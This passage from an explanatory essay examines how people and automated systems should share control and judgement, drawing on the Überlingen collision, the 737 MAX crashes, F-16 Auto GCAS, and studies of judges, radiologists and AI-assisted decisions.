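Most of the 18 studies used students, so professionals might respond differently. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four studies from nuclear power plant simulators. In one, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. Experts searched the records for moments when the crews had lost track of what was happening and picked out 17 probable cases, but a closer analysis did not show the expected harm.

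In another of the four studies, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without worsening the response to failures. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone and didn't have to use the automation.

Their strongest evidence is an experiment that Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled failures.

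Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer system that supported the crew kept working. It would be odd if a working assistant made it harder to deal with a broken valve. They raise other objections too:

- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.
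- Its measure of awareness asked which readings were important, not what the readings were. An operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- With eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a difference.
- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties with more automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered these criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. In a reply to another researcher, they argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to a power station. This is a good reason for caution about experiments on students, but it also limits how far Jamieson and Skraaning's own results apply to a lone driver or two pilots with a minute to act.

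The same uncertainty applies to chatbots and similar tools. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) argues that generative AI automates everything from gathering information to specifying actions, and that nobody knows whether the lumberjack effect applies to its users. It says researchers established the effect only in trained operators. That overstates the difference between those operators and generative AI users, since most participants in the meta-analysis were students who had learned the task for the experiment.

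The two sides' findings are compatible if the effect of more automation depends on what fails. When a valve sticks and the automation keeps working, more automation leaves the crew more time to deal with the valve. When the automation itself stops or makes a mistake, the crew must suddenly do work they have not been doing. Air France 447 and the Tempe crash were both failures of the second kind, so the nuclear experiment offers little reassurance about them.

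A better test would give licensed crews a support system that sometimes recommends a wrong step or stops working. Researchers would vary how much of the work the system does and measure performance before and after the fault. They would also ask the crews about the actual state of the plant, and use enough crews to detect a moderate effect. If crews with the most automation still coped as well as the others, Wickens and colleagues would have to accept that the lumberjack effect does not extend to trained crews in such plants. If they coped worse, Jamieson and Skraaning's result would apply only to failures in the plant itself.

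## Who should prevail when the person and the machine disagree in an emergency?

In an emergency, whichever side has reliable information and can still act in time should prevail, and everyone should know in advance which side that is. On Air France 447, the co-pilots alone had control once the autopilot disconnected. In other emergencies, the machine keeps acting or advising while a person tries to do the opposite.

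### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and advises pilots to climb or descend. When two such aircraft approach each other, their systems exchange data so that the advice in one cockpit is the opposite of the advice in the other. The German accident investigators' report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), gives this sequence:

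| Seconds before the collision | Events |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic. |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet. |
| 36 | The Tupolev begins to descend. In the same second, TCAS advises its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's pilot complies about two seconds later. |
| 33 | A pilot in the Tupolev points out the advice to climb. The commander replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
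| 30 | The Tupolev's flying pilot pulls the control column back, and the descent stops steepening. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction. Two seconds later, the pilot pushes the column forward again. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew tells the controller that it is descending on TCAS's advice. |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. The aircraft is still descending. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

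All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. The flying pilot briefly pulled on the column, which suggests that the Tupolev's crew hesitated until the controller spoke again.

The aircraft would have stayed apart if both crews had followed the controller or if both had followed TCAS. The controller had not told the Boeing to change height, so without TCAS it would have stayed at 36,000 feet. The Tupolev descended about 1,100 feet before the collision and would have passed that far below the Boeing. The table compares the possible combinations, assuming the Tupolev would have climbed as fast as the Boeing initially descended.

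| Boeing | Tupolev | Approximate vertical distance |
|---|---|---|
| stays level | descends, as the controller instructed | 1,100 feet |
| descends, as TCAS advised | climbs, as TCAS advised | 1,400 feet |
| stays level | climbs, as TCAS advised | 700 feet |
| descends, as TCAS advised | descends, as the controller instructed | 0 feet |

Only the last combination led to a collision, but neither crew could tell which one they were in. The controller couldn't tell either, because the Tupolev's crew never reported the advice to climb and the Boeing's crew reported its descent very late. A common rule lets each crew predict what the other will do, and this matters more than which source the rule favours.

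No such rule existed in 2002. The BFU found that the published regulations and instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. It also faulted the Swiss air navigation company for letting one controller work alone at night while the other rested.

In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller has told them to do the opposite. A controller who learns of a TCAS manoeuvre must not try to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, allows exceptions only for fundamentals such as avoiding terrain, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

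TCAS was a better choice than the controller for the last minute before a collision. The controller needed almost eight seconds to speak the first instruction, whereas TCAS advised both crews at the same moment. But the rule gives TCAS priority only over the controller. The pilots still fly the aircraft and can refuse advice that would endanger it.

### The 737 MAX crashes

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the machine was wrong and the pilots were entitled to override it. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor on one side of the aircraft measured too steep an angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

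On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the resulting cycle:

1. MCAS moved the stabilizer for about ten seconds, which pushed the nose down.
2. The pilots pressed switches on their control columns to move the stabilizer back.
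3. The sensor still gave too high a reading, so MCAS moved the stabilizer again about five seconds after the pilots had finished.

This happened more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered every movement but did not fully undo the last few, and all 189 people on board died.

Faster reactions would not have ended the cycle, unlike an oscillation that comes from the pilot's own delay. Lowering the nose could not correct a faulty sensor, so MCAS would have kept acting however quickly the pilots responded. Small shortfalls also add up. If the pilots undo a fraction q of each ten-second movement, then n movements leave

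n × 10 × (1 − q) seconds of uncorrected movement.

If each movement lasts 10 seconds and pilots undo 90% of it, 20 repetitions would leave 20 seconds of uncorrected movement, the equivalent of two full movements.

The pilots could have stopped MCAS for good with two cutout switches. A different crew had done this when the same fault occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, and had landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Indonesian investigators said the lack of guidance made it harder for crews to respond properly (quoted in The Jakarta Post, 2019).

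Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The crew apparently did use the cutout switches, but these also disconnected the pilots' own electric control of the stabilizer. The stabilizer was still in a nose-down position, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder showed two brief electric corrections, which suggests that someone had switched the system back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

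### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing relied on pilots to stop MCAS if it malfunctioned. The company assumed they would readily recognise the stabilizer's movement, counter it immediately and follow the runaway-stabilizer procedure. On that basis, it rated the malfunction as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", which meant less demanding safety requirements.

According to Indonesia's final report, Boeing had expected pilots to respond within three seconds, but the crews of the Lion Air accident flight and the flight before it took about eight. A pilot who takes eight seconds to react allows 80 percent of a ten-second movement, compared with 30 percent for one who reacts in three.

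Boeing's simulator tests helped to hide this difference because they reproduced the stabilizer's movement but not the faulty sensor that caused it. In the real flights, the sensor also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered alerts about airspeed and altitude. The airline pilots therefore faced several problems that seemed unrelated, instead of the single one the test pilots had to identify.

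The Indonesian investigators noted that Boeing's assumptions were wrong even though they followed industry guidelines. They also criticised the American regulator's certification of the aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that they criticised many errors by Lion Air's pilots and mechanics as well. The NTSB was more worried about other aircraft, because manufacturers were still using the same assessment process. It made seven recommendations to the regulator and later presented them to the US Senate.

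The regulator cleared a redesigned MAX to fly in November 2020. The new software compares both sensors and stays inactive if they disagree by more than a few degrees. This is sensible because software with only two sensors can detect a disagreement but can't determine which sensor is right. The software also acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the stabilizer so far that pilots can't hold the nose up with the column. Pilots must also practise the relevant failures in a simulator.

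### Taking control at the last moment

US Air Force F-16 fighters have software that takes control from the pilot to prevent a crash. Most F-16 pilots who die in accidents have flown an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often because they were disoriented or had lost consciousness in a tight turn. Warnings had not solved the problem, partly because an unconscious pilot can't respond to them. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, blamed frequent false alarms, which pilots quickly learned to ignore.

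The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, continually predicts the aircraft's path over a digital map of the terrain. It also calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. When that escape path is about to touch the ground, the software carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, lists the design rules in order of priority:

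1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions is the system's last priority because it must not cause accidents of its own, and because pilots can switch it off if it gets in their way. To avoid causing accidents, which is the first priority, the software checks its own data before taking control and acts only if it is reasonably certain not to make matters worse.

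To satisfy the second rule, engineers had to find out how late an automatic recovery must start to avoid being a nuisance. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes their method. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The engineers measured the time between the pull-up and the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground. If the software waits until that interval, an alert pilot will normally have acted already.

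Earlier systems had measured the margin in height instead of time. An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 265 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 5 degrees and 150 metres per second loses only about 20. A height limit that protected the first aircraft would constantly interrupt the second. Skoog's test plan reduced the time margin in steps from at least four seconds to 1.5. The disoriented pilots in Fitts and colleagues' 1951 report took about that long to begin moving the controls.

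In a later series of 103 test flights, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Two arrows on the pilot's display move towards each other as an intervention approaches, so a conscious pilot knows when the software is about to take control. Lyons and colleagues warn that some pilots might use the arrows to fly more dangerously, or do so because they trust the system.

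The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since 2014, according to figures in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). They come from the head of the Israeli division of Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system and was announcing a sale in December 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same count but still describes plans for 2019 and 2020 as future events, so the current total may be higher. One survivor was a student pilot who passed out in a high-speed manoeuvre. The software began the recovery, and the student regained consciousness and pulled up harder.

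Such a late trigger would be harder to use on an airliner, which can't pull up as sharply. From a 20-degree dive at 150 metres per second, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity loses roughly 35 metres of height, and one at twice the force of gravity loses about 140. The gentler recovery must start two seconds earlier, when the pilots may still be about to act. Boeing and Airbus had no plans for such a system when Aviation Today (2018) asked them. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) argue in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* that regulators could approve one that works through the existing autopilot in small private aircraft. Their experimental version rarely intervened needlessly, but they flew it for only about 61 hours.

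### When should the machine take control?

A simple calculation can show when an automatic intervention is worthwhile. Suppose a machine detects what looks like a fatal danger, and let

- p be the probability that the danger is real;
- m be the chance that the machine's action would avert it;
- h be the chance that the person would avert it without the machine;
- C be the chance that an unnecessary intervention would itself cause a crash.

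Taking control prevents more crashes than it causes if p × (m − h) is larger than (1 − p) × C. The danger must therefore be real with a probability of more than

C / (C + m − h)

This works only if m is larger than h. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Situation | m | h | C | Probability of real danger must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground 10 seconds away, false pull-up nearly harmless | 98% | 95% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
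| Ground 1 second away, false pull-up nearly harmless | 98% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ground 1 second away, false pull-up dangerous | 98% | 5% | 10% | 9.7% |
| Possible stall, alert pilots, false nose-down push dangerous | 90% | 80% | 10% | 50% |

The time available affects h, because the person must react in time and choose the right action. In a dive, waiting also gives better evidence of whether there is an emergency. Fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, so a dive with ten seconds left is rarely an emergency, but one with a second left almost always is. Auto GCAS waits until the danger is probably real and the pilot can probably no longer avert it.

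MCAS intervened based on a single sensor, when the pilots were alert and a false intervention could be fatal. Boeing assumed that pilots would always stop a false intervention within three seconds, before it did any harm, and this made the harm from a false intervention look small. A designer who relies on operators to correct the machine's mistakes therefore needs to measure how long they take to do so with all the alarms that would accompany the fault.

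The formula assumes that only one side acts. At Überlingen, either the controller's instruction or TCAS's advice alone would have prevented the collision, but together they caused it. Designers and regulators therefore also have to ensure that everyone who might act knows who has control.

### A human veto or a limit nobody can cross?

The best argument for a human veto is that a machine can't always detect that its own information is wrong. The crew on the earlier Lion Air flight noticed the stabilizer moving by itself, and they could test their suspicion by turning the system off, on and off again. If Boeing had made MCAS impossible to disconnect, that flight might have crashed too.

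A fixed limit can also rule out the only action that would work. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew recovered with a pull-up that loaded the aircraft to about twice its design limit. Software that enforced the limit might have prevented the recovery, although it might also have prevented the fall by stopping the aircraft from rolling too far.

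The argument for limiting the human veto is that people also override machines that are right. The operators at Three Mile Island reduced emergency cooling that the reactor needed, and the Tupolev's crew descended against correct automated advice. Both groups had a plausible reason, and a right of veto let them act on it. A veto also doesn't help someone who is unconscious or has less than a second to use it.

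But a limit is only as reliable as its sensors. Air France 447 normally had protection against stalling, but its computers withdrew it when the airspeed readings failed. That was reasonable, because software acting on a bad reading can help cause a crash, as MCAS did. But it left the pilots without protection when they most needed it, so such limits can't replace training in flying without them.

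A limit that the operator cannot override is easiest to justify when the danger develops faster than people can react, independent sensors confirm it, and a false intervention is brief and harmless. In other cases, the operator should have a veto that takes a single obvious action, stays in force until they cancel it, and leaves them able to control the machine. The veto over MCAS failed the last requirement because it also disabled the pilots' electric trim control. Countering MCAS with the switches on the control column worked for only five seconds.

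Auto GCAS acts without the pilot's permission but lets the pilot override it. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats the override as a basic requirement, along with not injuring the pilot or making the aircraft uncontrollable. This arrangement works well for an unconscious pilot, who won't resist the recovery, and for an alert one who can see that the terrain map is wrong. It works less well for a pilot who is conscious but disoriented, and who may fight a correct recovery because it feels wrong. Removing the override would protect the disoriented pilot, but the alert pilot could no longer stop a recovery triggered by a faulty map. The better choice depends on which situation is more common, and a dozen saved aircraft are too few to establish that.

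## Does giving a person the final say make a machine's judgements more accurate?

Giving a person the final say makes a machine's judgements more accurate only if the person can tell its errors from its correct answers. The more accurate the machine is, the better the person has to be at telling them apart. The pilots who faced MCAS or TCAS had seconds to decide whether to trust the system. Judges and doctors who review a computer's advice usually have longer, so their reaction time matters much less than whether they override the advice in the right cases.

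### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions and a person can reverse any answer. Let

- e be the machine's error rate;
- a be the share of its errors that the person overrides;
- b be the share of its correct answers that the person overrides.

Overriding an error adds a correct answer, and overriding a correct answer removes one. Accuracy therefore changes by

a × e − b × (1 − e)

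Giving a person the final say improves accuracy only if a/b is greater than (1 − e)/e, where e is the machine's error rate, a is the chance that the person overrides an error, and b is the chance that they override a correct answer. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the person must be more than 9 times as likely to override an error as a correct answer. If it is right 99% of the time, they must be more than 99 times as likely.

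The table follows one reviewer, who overrides half of the machine's errors and 5% of its correct answers, through 10,000 cases.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,500 | 350 | 81.5% |
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 90.5% |
| 95% | 250 | 475 | 92.8% |
| 99% | 50 | 495 | 94.6% |

The reviewer is equally careful in every row. If an organisation replaced its 90% accurate machine with the 99% accurate one and kept the reviewer, its final decisions would gain less than half of the machine's improvement in accuracy.

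A person who overrides the machine every time they disagree with it replaces its answers with their own. If they are right 80% of the time working alone, the final accuracy is 80%, however accurate the machine is.

A person who is less accurate than the machine overall can still improve its accuracy by overriding it selectively. Suppose they have decisive evidence in one case in ten, are right in 99% of those cases, and override the machine only then. If their mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, they raise the accuracy of a 90% machine to 90.9%. They don't improve a 99% machine, because their overrides are no more reliable than its own judgements.

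The formula counts all errors equally, but some are often more harmful than others. A missed tumour, for example, is usually worse than an unnecessary second scan. If the errors a reviewer removes are ten times as harmful as the ones they introduce, the required ratio for a machine that is 99% accurate falls from 99 to 9.9. A reviewer may then reduce harm while lowering accuracy, and a study that measures only accuracy will not show this reduction.

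### Experiments on people working with AI

Most experimenters compare the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Augmentation means that the person and machine together do better than the person alone, and synergy means that they outperform both the person alone and the machine alone. Many studies test only for augmentation, but a person can do much better with a machine's help and still make the machine's answers worse.

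*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are directly relevant to the value of giving a person the final say.

To compare different tasks, they used a measure called Hedges' g. It divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores, and then shrinks the result slightly for small samples:

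g ≈ (average 1 − average 2) / standard deviation × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

where N is the total number of participants in the two groups. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points.

The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026. It covered only generative AI, and almost none of its studies overlap with the earlier ones.

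| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effects from 74 papers | 1,955 effects from 420 papers |
| Kind of AI | mostly not generative | generative |
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 effects) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But on average, the person and the AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone.

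### Who is better alone?

An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows that giving a person the final say can make judgements more or less accurate. People did different tasks using the same interface and equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

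With the hotel reviews, overriding the AI at every disagreement would have given 55% accuracy, the same as people alone. Overriding it in a random two out of every nine disagreements would have given exactly the 69% that people achieved with the final say. The result therefore gives no evidence that they knew when to override the AI.

In the bird task, people who had the final say scored 90%. Choosing at random between their own answers and the AI's would have scored between 73% and 81%, so they must have known when to trust the AI.

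The 2024 meta-analysis found the same pattern across experiments. When people were better than AI alone, the combination outperformed both (g = +0.46 compared with the better of the two). When AI was better, the combination did worse than AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the bird and hotel-review results, where the AI was equally accurate on both tasks and only the people's ability differed.

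If the hypothesis is right, giving a person the final say will improve fewer kinds of judgement as AI gets better. In the 2026 data, AI alone already outperformed people alone on decision tasks, which involve choosing from a fixed set of options. The two performed about equally on creation tasks, such as writing.

In the 2024 data, showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference, but in the 2026 data, people gained more from AI that gave explanations. Explanations may lead people to follow the AI more often, which would help when the AI is usually right but wouldn't help them find its errors.

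### How far to trust the averages

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2024 figures come mostly from simple systems that predate today's leading language models. The 2026 meta-analysis has weaknesses of its own, but it found the same pattern with generative AI, which largely resolves this objection.

The finding on synergy comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained statistically significant. Some experiments measured speed instead of accuracy, and a person who checks an AI's work will almost always take longer than the AI alone. The overall figure may therefore understate how well people judge.

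The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination, because luck helps decide which of two measured scores is higher. If people and AI were equally good and the experimenters measured each 50 times, the higher score would on average overstate their true ability by about 0.08 on the same scale, which is too little to explain the result.

The figure for augmentation may be too high. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

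The results behind both averages also vary widely. About 93% of that variation reflects real differences between experiments, not chance, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. The comparisons between kinds of task or AI are exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for making many of them.

AI agents did nearly all the work of this meta-analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. A model from a different company rechecked a random sample of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about which papers to include based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks used equally small samples. These results are reassuring about the numbers from the included papers, but less so about papers the agents may have missed.

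### Judges who override a bail algorithm

Experiments often use students or paid online participants, who have little at stake. Judges who set bail are experienced and are responsible for deciding whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail before trial. In many American courts, an algorithm predicts whether the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again if released.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines what happens when judges override an algorithm's pretrial recommendations. Its data come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

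The main difficulty is that nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Courts assign cases largely by chance, and some judges release more people than others, so the researchers used the behaviour of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate roughly how similar defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved.

They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. Random overriding makes a equal to b in the formula, and it lowers accuracy whenever the machine is right more than half the time. For example, if a machine is right 80% of the time, randomly overriding one in ten of its answers reduces accuracy to 74%.

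The judges had little chance to learn from these mistakes, because a judge never finds out that they wrongly jailed someone, though they may read in the newspaper about someone they wrongly released.

The other 10% of judges are the best evidence for overrides. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, their overrides were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to dramatic events, though the evidence for this is only suggestive.

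A court could in principle let only the judges who outperform the algorithm override it. It would first need to check that they still outperform it on new cases, since a few may have done so by luck. It would also need to explain to the other judges why they had lost a power that their colleagues kept.

### Radiologists who see an AI's predictions

In 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues published a working paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, on an experiment with 180 professional radiologists. The radiologists examined chest X-rays of past patients and estimated how likely various conditions were. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history.

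Seeing the clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, but seeing the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. The predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although both were based on the same X-ray.

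Suppose half of all patients have a certain condition, and a radiologist and an AI each estimate from an X-ray that a patient has an 80% chance of having it, or odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence is independent, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. If both relied on the same shadow, the AI adds no evidence and the probability is still 80%. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight will stay too close to their own estimate when the AI has detected something they missed, while one who treats shared evidence as independent will be too confident.

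The researchers concluded that unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI rather than both, an arrangement the next section discusses.

Hospitals can't easily tell which radiologists will use AI well. Feiyang Yu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 that, among 140 radiologists, years of experience, specialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit from AI help.

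The radiologists had the patients' history and the AI did not, which is the most encouraging point for those who want a human to have the final say. Radiologists will lose some of this advantage if hospitals give future systems the history too.

### Automation bias and unwarranted distrust

People with the final say can fail in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and it lowers *a*, the share of errors they catch. Unwarranted distrust raises *b*, the share of correct answers they wrongly change.

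If a person accepts all of the machine's judgements, a and b are both zero and the final accuracy is exactly the machine's. Automation bias alone therefore makes a veto useless, whereas unwarranted distrust can make the result less accurate than having no veto. But a useless veto is dangerous when others rely on it. Boeing relied on pilots to correct MCAS failures, and a hospital might likewise buy a less accurate AI because it expects doctors to catch the errors.

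The same group of people can have both problems. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

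Even the most experienced radiologists corrected only 45% of the AI's errors, and they changed 18% of its correct suggestions. At those rates, they would improve an AI's accuracy only if it was right less than about 71% of the time. The least experienced corrected about 20% of the errors and changed about 20% of the correct suggestions, so they would improve an AI's accuracy only if it was wrong more often than right.

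Margondai and colleagues call the automatic acceptance of AI output the main failure of teams of people and AI. The mammogram experiment supports this, but the other studies of professionals point more towards distrust. Most of the judges made overrides that did not help, and Agarwal's radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Reviewers see many of a machine's errors because their job is to look for them, and experiments published in 2015 by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

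People also follow or override a machine for reasons other than trust. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may expect less blame for releasing someone who later commits a crime if the algorithm recommended release.

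Elections also affect how closely judges follow algorithms. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct before trial changed little. Detaining more people should reduce misconduct at least slightly, because defendants in jail can't skip court dates. Either there were few extra detentions, or most of those defendants would have behaved well anyway. In both cases, pressure to follow the algorithm more often did not noticeably improve judges' decisions.

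### Where people have judged better

People are most useful when they have information the machine lacks, including evidence that it has broken down. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who take calls about possible child abuse see an algorithm's risk score for each child. A technical fault made the system show wrong scores for some children. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that the workers were less likely to follow the score in these cases, although nobody had told them about the fault. They also had the caller's account and other information about the family, so they could see that some scores made no sense.

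People may also judge better than machines where no test can settle who is right. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers assessed each proposal, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores.

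The final test contained 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart and had been strongly confident after the discussion, and that researcher's preference counted as the correct answer. Other researchers agreed with it an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Almost all the other models did no better than chance.

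The models near chance included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses can easily score from 40% to 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

Giving a person the final say would improve the accuracy of a machine that is right 60% of the time if the person is more than 1.5 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a correct one. A researcher who is right 77% of the time and overrides the machine at every disagreement is more than three times as likely to override a wrong answer as a correct one, and would raise accuracy by 17 points.

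The test's main weakness is that it assumes the researchers' preferences are correct. If a model picks the proposal that would have led to better research, but the researchers preferred the other, the test counts its answer as wrong. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time on pairs of proposals that answered the same question, little better than a coin toss. Baig and colleagues had to select pairs carefully to find clear preferences, so the researchers' advantage may not extend to closer choices.

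Some of the models' failures may also be easy to fix. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models did 17 points better on the 18 pairs it affected. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had used little computation and no web search. The researchers and Fable 5 might both do better with more time.

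A fairer test would be to carry out both proposals in some pairs and compare the results. This would be expensive, but it would show whether the researchers can recognise good research or only share each other's tastes.

Other tests suggest that people's advantage is narrower than TASTE implies. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI designs experiments, the best model outperformed human experts. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. People may therefore keep an advantage longer in choosing questions than in designing studies.

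### Measuring whether overrides help

An organisation can check whether its reviewers help by recording what the machine recommended, what the person decided and what turned out to be right, and then calculating a and b. This gets harder as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors from which to estimate a. In 1,000 cases, a machine that is 90% accurate makes about 100 errors, but one that is 99% accurate makes only about 10. If the reviewer catches 5 of those 10, the 95% confidence interval for a runs from 19% to 81%.

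A quicker method is to plant errors. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags to see whether the screeners notice. Planted errors provide plenty of data, but only about the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

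## Which divisions of work do better than the person or the machine alone?

A person and a machine can do better together than either does alone if they make different mistakes and the person isn't relied on to catch the machine's mistakes. People who review an AI's answers usually do worse than whichever of the two is better alone. Instead of relying on review, the machine can select the cases that need more people, people can take only the cases where the machine's confidence is low, or both can judge every case separately. In continuous tasks such as driving, the person and the machine can share the controls or take turns.

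### Sorting cases by risk

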